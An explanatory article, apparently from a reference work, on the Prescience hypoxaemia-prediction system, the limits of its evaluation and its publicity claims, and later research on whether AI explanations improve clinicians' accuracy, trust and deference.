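To measure the effect of the explanation, the team would have needed a third condition in which doctors saw the record and the predicted risk without the coloured bar. Without that condition, the published results don't show whether the explanation improved the doctors' predictions. If doctors in the third condition had scored 0.70 on the real-time task, the explanation would account for most of the rise from 0.66 to 0.78. If they had scored 0.78, it would have added nothing, and if they had scored 0.80, it would have made their predictions slightly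 worse.

The predicted risk alone could plausibly have produced the whole gain. It was more accurate than the doctors' own estimates, so doctors who moved their estimates partway towards it would usually improve. The explanation could also have helped by persuading doctors to move further, or harmed by giving them reasons to disagree when the model was right. Later researchers have run studies that include the missing condition, in which doctors see the risk without an explanation.

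A second replay test at the University of Washington improved on the Prescience test in several ways but left out the same comparison. In *Intraoperative prediction of postanaesthesia care unit hypotension* (2021), Palla, Hyland and colleagues asked nine anaesthesiologists to predict low blood pressure in the recovery room. Bala Nair and Monica Vavilala of the Prescience team also worked on the study. No investigator served as a test subject, and the team calculated beforehand how many cases it needed. Each doctor first estimated the risk without help, then revised the estimate after seeing the model's score together with its five most important features.

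The results were similar. With the model's help, the doctors' AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.74, while the model alone reached 0.82. This time the researchers tested the gap between the assisted doctors and the model, and it was significant (P = 0.014). Most doctors changed their estimates only slightly. Palla and colleagues acknowledge that the design may partly explain this, since people who have just committed to a number tend to stay close to it. The Prescience test avoided that problem because its doctors gave only one estimate for each case.

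### Trust

The Prescience team argued that doctors find it hard to trust a prediction without an explanation, and that understanding a prediction leads to appropriate trust, but they did not measure trust. The Allen School, the university's school of computer science, repeated the argument in its news post *"Prescience" interpretable machine-learning system for predicting complications during surgery*, writing that predictions with explanations can help doctors reach "an appropriate level of trust in the model".

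The doctors in the test supplied only risk estimates. The team does not report asking them whether they trusted Prescience, understood its explanations or would want to use it. Its only survey, on risk factors for hypoxaemia, came before the doctors had used the system. Even so, Erion and colleagues cited the preprint for the "observation" that explanations are essential for doctors to trust and use a clinical model. The preprint contains an argument for this but no data.

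The test gives indirect evidence of how far the doctors relied on Prescience. Their scores moved most of the way towards Prescience's, so they evidently used it. To trust a model appropriately, though, a doctor must follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The team could have checked this by comparing the doctors' assisted estimates on cases where Prescience was right with those where it was badly wrong. Other researchers could still attempt this, because the journal published the test's raw data as supplementary tables. The team remarked that doctors who departed from the model were usually mistaken, which suggests that they trusted it too little on these cases.

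Palla and colleagues did ask about trust, in a questionnaire for all nine doctors and interviews with four. The doctors said they valued and trusted the model in general, but doubted it when its predictions and features did not fit their clinical judgement. The list of features did little to resolve those doubts. One doctor said that looking at the features "did not get me closer to confidence one way or the other". The display in that study was simpler than Prescience's chart, so the comment may not apply fully to Prescience, but doctors most need an explanation when they doubt a prediction. Wang and colleagues report in their 2026 review of explainable AI in anaesthesiology that the field still has no standard framework for evaluating such systems.

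### The doctors and the setting

The five doctors had between 3 and 26 years of experience after residency, with a median of 7. The team warned that this level of experience may not be typical, because nurse anaesthetists and doctors in training also provide anaesthesia. Less experienced staff might benefit more from Prescience or be more easily misled by it, and the test cannot show which.

The doctors were also co-authors of the paper. The journal's contribution statement credits Mayumi Horibe, Michael Eisses, Trevor Adams, David Liston and Daniel King-Wai Low with performing the web-based experiments and providing survey data. They could see whether the coloured bar was on the screen, so they were not blind to the condition, and as co-authors they had an interest in the system's success. This could have affected the result without any impropriety, because a doctor who expects the tool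 to work may defer to it more readily than a sceptical colleague would.

Four of the five anaesthesiologists worked at Seattle Children's Hospital, according to the University of Washington press release. The recorded operations came from the University of Washington Medical Center and Harborview Medical Center, neither of which is a children's hospital. Doctors who mostly treat children might find it harder to judge the risk for an adult trauma patient. If so, their unassisted scores would understate how well anaesthesiologists at those two hospitals could do. The team did not report how often the five treated patients like those in the test.

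The doctors also could not see or examine the patient. Erion and colleagues, who reused the doctors' predictions, point out that anaesthesiologists train to manage an unconscious patient, not to forecast hypoxaemia from a screen. They also wonder whether the doctors might have done better with less data, because the full record could have distracted them from SpO2. But a doctor using a web page can give each prediction full attention, which is often impossible during an operation. The doctors' unassisted accuracy in a real operating room could therefore be higher or lower than 0.66.

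The test's larger limitation is that nobody treated a patient, so it provides no evidence about whether a warning would lead to the right action in time to prevent hypoxaemia, or whether patients would do better. The team called their work "an initial attempt" and noted that they had not examined particular types of surgery separately. They said prospective trials during live operations were necessary before hospitals deployed Prescience, to verify the improvement seen in recorded cases.

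### The 2.4 million figure

The best-known claim about Prescience is that it could help doctors anticipate 2.4 million more episodes of hypoxaemia a year in the United States. The team got this number by extrapolating from the real-time test to the country's 30 million annual operations. They assumed that doctors currently anticipate 15% of hypoxaemic events while SpO2 is still 95% or higher, and estimated that Prescience could raise this to 30%.

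The team did not measure the 15% in practice. In the test, the share of events a doctor catches depends on the threshold at which an estimate counts as a warning, and the team could have chosen any threshold. They do not explain how they calculated the doubling, but presumably they found the point on the unassisted doctors' curve where they caught 15% of events, then looked up how many the assisted doctors caught with the same rate of false alarms. The doubling is specific to that point, since no system could double the figure if doctors already anticipated 60% of events.

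An increase from 15% to 30% yields 2.4 million extra events only if there are 16 million events a year, or slightly more than one for every two operations. The team did not state this total or explain how they estimated it. The total may be reasonable for their definition, since Chen and colleagues counted about 2.3 episodes per operation in the Seattle data, and only some of those would have followed a stable period.

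But the 16 million figure counts events, and one patient can have several. *The oxygen reserve index (ORI)*, an article on another way of monitoring oxygen, cites an analysis of 95,407 anaesthesia records in which 6.8% of patients had an SpO2 below 90% during surgery. At that rate, about 2 million of the 30 million patients would have such an event each year, fewer than the 2.4 million extra episodes that Prescience is supposed to help doctors anticipate. The two figures do not contradict each other, because they are based on different thresholds and the first counts patients while the second counts episodes, but a reader could easily mistake the second for a number of patients.

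The estimate also leaves out false alarms. Even if assisted and unassisted doctors had the same false-alarm rate, the number of unnecessary warnings across 30 million operations could be very large.

Lundberg and colleagues included the 2.4 million figure in the preprint's abstract but dropped both it and the word "preventable" from the journal's abstract. They estimated that 20% of the risk prediction came from factors under the doctor's control. Because this is a share of the model's prediction, it does not show how many events a doctor could prevent.

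The stronger claim returned in the publicity. The University of Washington announced that Prescience could improve doctors' ability to "anticipate and prevent" 2.4 million more cases a year. The Allen School was more careful and wrote "anticipated and potentially prevented". The technology news site GeekWire left out anticipation and wrote that the researchers had "found" that Prescience could help prevent 2.4 million cases. A one-line summary on the publisher's community site, *Explainable AI predicts blood-oxygen levels during anaesthesia*, said in the present tense that the system "helps anaesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery". No hospital had used it in an operation, as the university and GeekWire both acknowledged elsewhere in their accounts.

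The university also reported that Prescience improved the doctors' predictions by 16 percent before surgery and 12 percent in real time. These are percentage-point differences between the AUCs (0.76 minus 0.60 and 0.78 minus 0.66). The relative increases are about 27 and 18 percent. GeekWire repeated the university's figures but called them gains in the ability to "diagnose" hypoxaemia, although the doctors were predicting a condition that had not yet occurred.

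Both also reported that assisted doctors could tell the two kinds of case apart about 80% of the time. This fairly describes an AUC of 0.76 or 0.78 if it refers to pairs of cases, one of each kind, but it doesn't mean the doctors would be right about 80% of individual patients. Where only 1.7% of time points precede hypoxaemia, someone who never predicted it would be right at 98.3% of them and have an AUC of 0.5.

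## What later studies found about explanations for clinicians

Within a year of the Prescience paper, Gordon, Grantcharov and Rudzicz (2019) published *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Safe Intraoperative Decision Support* in *JAMA Surgery*. They wrote that surgical teams had until then been able to do little to anticipate harmful events, but that operating-room data and explainable AI could together help teams "anticipate, understand, and prevent" them. Lundberg and colleagues had designed Prescience for this purpose.

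The argument for explanations is that a doctor who knows the reason for a warning can act on it, and that a doctor who sees a bad reason can tell that the model is wrong. Wang and colleagues illustrate the first point with a model that gives a patient a 78% risk of low blood pressure after the start of anaesthesia. The anaesthesiologist can't tell from the number alone what to change. If the display also lists the dose of propofol (a common anaesthetic) as a main factor, the doctor can start by considering the dose, though Wang and colleagues warn that this is not a treatment instruction. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, describes the hope that context for an AI suggestion will help doctors reject unsafe advice.

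Clinicians say they want explanations. In a survey of acute-care staff in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% agreed that understanding how an AI system produces its output increases their trust, while only 47% agreed that such systems are reliable and accurate. But clinicians may want explanations without benefiting from them, and experiments have measured at least four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how often the doctor is right. Acceptance is how far the doctor moves towards the model's answer. Trust is an attitude, usually measured with a questionnaire. Justified trust means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An explanation that raises acceptance improves accuracy when the model is right and reduces it when the model is wrong.

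### Accuracy with and without an explanation

The 2018 test had no condition in which doctors saw the prediction alone. *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, a 2023 study by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, included one. In it, 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. For each scan, the doctor gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could revise, then saw a colour map of the regions that had most influenced the model and could revise again. Average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the colour map as well. The last gain was not statistically significant (P = 0.35), and the model scored 88.0% on its own.

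The counts of individual decisions are a more direct test of the claim about catching errors. The model was wrong in 89 of the 759 decisions. The doctors were right in 50 of those 89 before they saw its answer, 42 after they saw it, and 43 after they saw the colour map, so the explanation recovered only one of the eight correct answers lost. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the maps, which showed the parts of the image the model had relied on but gave no clinical reason. Prescience lists the factors behind each prediction, so an anaesthesiologist has more to check than these neurosurgeons had.

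Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found that the average can hide large differences between clinicians. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head, without the usual measurements. They judged 65 images unaided, then with a model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of images from the training data. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation, but again only the first drop was significant.

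Six of the ten clinicians became more accurate when shown the explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One of the four said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates. Age, experience, attitude to AI and everything else the researchers knew beforehand failed to predict who would benefit. Clinicians who later called the explanations helpful were more likely to have improved. Some of the variation may be due to chance or practice, because no group repeated the task with the estimate alone.

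The largest of these experiments is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public on skin disease. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. Each physician saw 12 photographs and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each, with and without AI help. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of four displays: the prediction with a confidence level, or the same prediction with a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a large language model.

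The physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases without help. The plain prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The 8.1-point difference was not significant, and the confidence interval for the effect of adding the explanation runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reported for MIT News that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but the data are also consistent with the written explanation making no difference or helping slightly.

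| Study | Doctors alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 82.5% correct | 87.7% | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 23.5 days' error | 15.7 days | 14.3 days | 9.4 days |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | 11.5% correct | 25.8 points higher | 17.7 points higher (written explanation) | About 79% |

In all three studies, seeing the prediction made clinicians much more accurate, and adding the explanation brought no significant further gain. If the same holds for Prescience, most of the improvement in the 2018 test came from the predicted risk. But all three studies used images, and none used Shapley values. Unlike a highlighted patch of an image, Prescience's explanations can be checked against a separate instrument. For example, an anaesthesiologist who reads "low tidal volume" can check the ventilator.

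### When an explanation makes people defer

The public's results in the skin study show how an explanation can raise average accuracy without helping people spot errors. Participants had to tell melanoma from a harmless mole, and they followed the AI more often when it gave a fluent reason. When the AI was right, its prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and adding a written explanation increased the gain to 13.4. When the AI was wrong, its prediction alone lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and adding the explanation increased the loss to 21.1.

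This helped overall because the AI was right on ten of every twelve images. The written explanation scored 4.8 points higher than the plain prediction when the AI was right and 6.5 points lower when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, the written explanation would be worse than the plain prediction if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

The explanations were also weak because GPT-4V, a language model from 2023, wrote them to justify an answer that a separate image classifier had already given. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V supplied matching reasons, such as an asymmetrical shape. SHAP at least calculates its shares from the model that made the prediction. Wang and colleagues expect language models to turn SHAP values into plain sentences for anaesthesiologists. They recommend tying every sentence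 to a verified value, since a readable but unreliable summary could be worse than the raw chart.

Physicians lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, and 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more. But this is weak evidence that experts resist bad advice, because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time on their own and so had few correct answers to lose. Jin and colleagues' neurosurgeons, who started at 82.5% accuracy, did lose some accuracy when the AI was wrong.

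The results also depended on whether physicians gave their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. With written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw the AI's diagnosis first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This would be hard to do with Prescience, because an anaesthesiologist can't record a forecast before every one-minute update.

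### Acceptance, trust and justified trust

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), the study closest to Prescience in method, measured clinicians' acceptance of a system's advice. In it, 63 surgeons and physicians decided on blood products for patients about to have surgery, before and after seeing the advice. The system gave its result alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. Each format had six written cases, and the researchers varied the order of the formats.

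They measured acceptance as the weight of advice, which is also one of Nicolson and colleagues' measures:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{model's estimate}}.$$

A doctor who first estimates 20, sees the model's figure of 24 and settles on 23 has a weight of advice of 0.75. Among residents, the average was 0.51 with the result alone, 0.59 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical interpretation. Among senior doctors, it rose from 0.34 to 0.57 and then 0.73. Among doctors in surgical departments, the differences between formats were small and not significant. Over the whole group, the clinical interpretation increased acceptance compared with both other formats, and doctors who accepted more advice also tended to report more trust and satisfaction. These measures show that the wording of an explanation can persuade doctors,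 but not that the doctors ordered blood more appropriately.

Findings on trust are mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that an AI system that explained its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms increased dermatologists' trust and confidence compared with conventional AI. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, clinicians also became slightly more confident in their own estimates after seeing explanations, but they did not trust the model more. Their average agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5, which was just short of statistical significance.

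In the brain tumour study, figures for the model's past performance did more to raise the neurosurgeons' trust than its explanations did. Their trust rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw the figures, and it was 6.6 after they had used the model's predictions and explanations on 25 scans.

In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) describe the aim as enough trust for clinicians to use a system, but not so much that they defer to it when it is wrong. Orlowska's thesis on decisions to admit or discharge COVID-19 patients gives an example of too much trust. Clinicians who saw explanations followed 86% of the models' advice, though the models had classified only 50% of the cases correctly.

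Nicolson and colleagues measured, case by case, whether clinicians' trust in the model was justified. They counted a response as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was more accurate than the clinician's own first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was less accurate. Clinicians responded appropriately 65.8% of the time with the model's estimate alone and 69.2% with an explanation added, but the difference was not significant. With explanations, they were more than twice as likely to ignore a better estimate as to follow a worse one. The anaesthesiologists in the Prescience test also erred towards relying too little on the model.

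The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, however, describes an experiment that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones than clinicians who saw none. So explanations can help clinicians judge recommendations in at least some settings, as advocates of explanations expect.

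*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, counts 33 studies that measured how explanations affected trust, and 24 of them found a positive effect. Only six studies measured the effect on safety. Two of those found a benefit and two found harm. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that the correctness of the AI and the clinician's prior attitude to it had more consistent effects than explainability did.

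Interviews suggest one reason why explanations help clinicians catch few errors. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses correct alerts with conflicting explanations from two methods. In one case, the main factor from one method matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. The clinicians were not much concerned, as long as the alert was accurate. They valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations, and expected to need them less as they got used to a tool. Skipping explanations is a sensible way to save time, but a doctor who has stopped reading them can't use them to notice when the model fails.

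### Interpretable models instead of explanations

A month after *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published Prescience, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against its approach of explaining a black box, a model whose workings people can't follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wrote that this approach is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm. She wants developers to build models that people can understand directly, such as a short scoring rule, which needs no separate explanation that might misdescribe it.

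For predictions made before surgery, a linear model was almost as accurate as Prescience, so following Rudin's advice to use a readable model would have sacrificed little accuracy. During surgery the linear model did clearly worse, and a hospital would have to weigh readability against more mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that in several recent anaesthesia studies a lasso regression, the same type of linear model, matched or nearly matched more complex models. They also mention a compromise in which a complex model makes the prediction and the doctor sees a simplified approximation of it. That would bring back the gap between model and explanation that Rudin wants to remove.

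Lundberg said on Podcast.__init__ that people easily confuse being able to follow a model's steps with having an answer to their question. Someone can work through a small decision tree by hand and still not know which feature mattered most. An anaesthesiologist who wants to know what is driving a patient's risk might therefore need something like a Shapley value even for a readable model. This counts against Rudin's position, though Lundberg was not replying to it.

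A readable model would not fix the problem of proxies such as succinylcholine either. A linear model trained on the same hospital records could also give the drug a positive weight. Someone checking the model would find that weight more easily, but it still would not show that the drug causes low blood oxygen.

Nicolson and colleagues' experiment is also relevant to the dispute, because their model was interpretable by design. It made its estimates by comparing parts of the new image with parts of training images, and the display showed the most important comparisons. Four of the ten clinicians still did worse with them, so an explanation can accurately show how a model makes its estimates and still confuse readers.

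### Validation instead of explanations

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubted that current explanation methods could deliver trust, transparency or protection from bias for decisions about individual patients. They recommended thorough validation, both where the model was built and elsewhere, as a more direct route to those goals. In a related argument, reported in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Babic and colleagues call after-the-fact explanations "fool's gold" because they give people the false impression that they understand the model.

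A wrong prediction can come with a plausible reason. If Prescience attributes a high risk to low tidal volume, the doctor still has to decide whether tidal volume is low enough to matter in this patient. Accuracy doesn't guarantee sensible reasons either. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of models that predicted deaths in intensive care. The important features differed considerably between models and often conflicted with medical theory.

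Anaesthesia already has tools that were validated without being explained. Anaesthesiologists use the bispectral index, which scores the depth of anaesthesia from brain waves, although its manufacturer has never disclosed the full calculation. According to Wang and colleagues, it became accepted through clinical trials. The Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns of low blood pressure, is also proprietary, and randomised trials have shown that it reduces the total time patients spend with low blood pressure.

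Ketamine raises the bispectral index misleadingly, and electrical activity from muscles can distort it. Doctors could not inspect the calculation, so they had to discover each of these failures in practice. Validation also measures how often a model is right across many patients, while a doctor still has to judge the individual patient. An explanation could in principle help with that, for instance by showing that a high risk depends on a reading from a loose sensor. Developers can provide both explanations and outside validation, but Prescience has only the explanations.

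Developers also have a legal reason to keep offering explanations, because the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to interpret the systems' output correctly. The Act does not require a breakdown of each patient's risk like the one in Prescience. Nicolson and colleagues point out that the rule is based on an assumed benefit that some clinicians in their study did not get.

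### Prescience and explainable AI in anaesthesia

Prescience has influenced anaesthesia less than SHAP, the explanation method behind it. Wang and colleagues call SHAP the dominant explanation method in anaesthesia prediction research and cite Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on it. They do not cite the Prescience paper, and low blood oxygen is not among the five areas they cover. Lundberg had moved to Microsoft Research by 2021, and the Seattle group's later work on low blood oxygen focused on improving predictions and transferring models between hospitals.

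The most developed example in the review is a model that predicts lung complications after surgery, built from the records of 10,284 patients aged 65 and over. It had an AUC of about 0.88, while a conventional risk score did little better than guessing. Among the factors an anaesthesiologist can control, SHAP ranked three ventilation measures highest, including driving pressure, the pressure that inflates the lungs with each breath. The developers have put a 20-variable version online. As with inspired oxygen in Prescience, the ranking can help researchers choose what to test, but it can't show that changing the ventilator settings would protect patients.

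Wang and colleagues found no prospective trial in anaesthesia (one that follows patients from the start of the study) comparing AI predictions with and without explanations. They state this gap without qualification, although their search was targeted, not exhaustive. Trials have tested a warning system for low blood pressure that doesn't explain its predictions, but many models that do provide explanations have not been tested in trials.

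A proposed trial would compare three groups: usual care, care with predictions alone, and care with predictions and explanations. Researchers would record whether doctors changed drug doses and whether patients had fewer complications. This would test the claim that doctors can act on the reasons given for a prediction. The image studies did not address that claim because their participants made no treatment decisions. The trial would also need many patients, since the difference between the two AI groups may be small.

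Lundberg now sees bedside use as the less typical case. On the podcast, he called model debugging "the easiest off the shelf use of explainability tools today", especially for data scientists. A data scientist can spend days on a strange result, retrain the model and check again, while an anaesthesiologist has minutes and can't change the model. Such checking can reveal, for example, that a protective drug can raise a patient's predicted risk. But Nicolson and colleagues cite work in which explanations failed to reveal misleading correlations that a model had learned, so a developer who sees nothing odd in the SHAP values still has to test the model on patients from another hospital.
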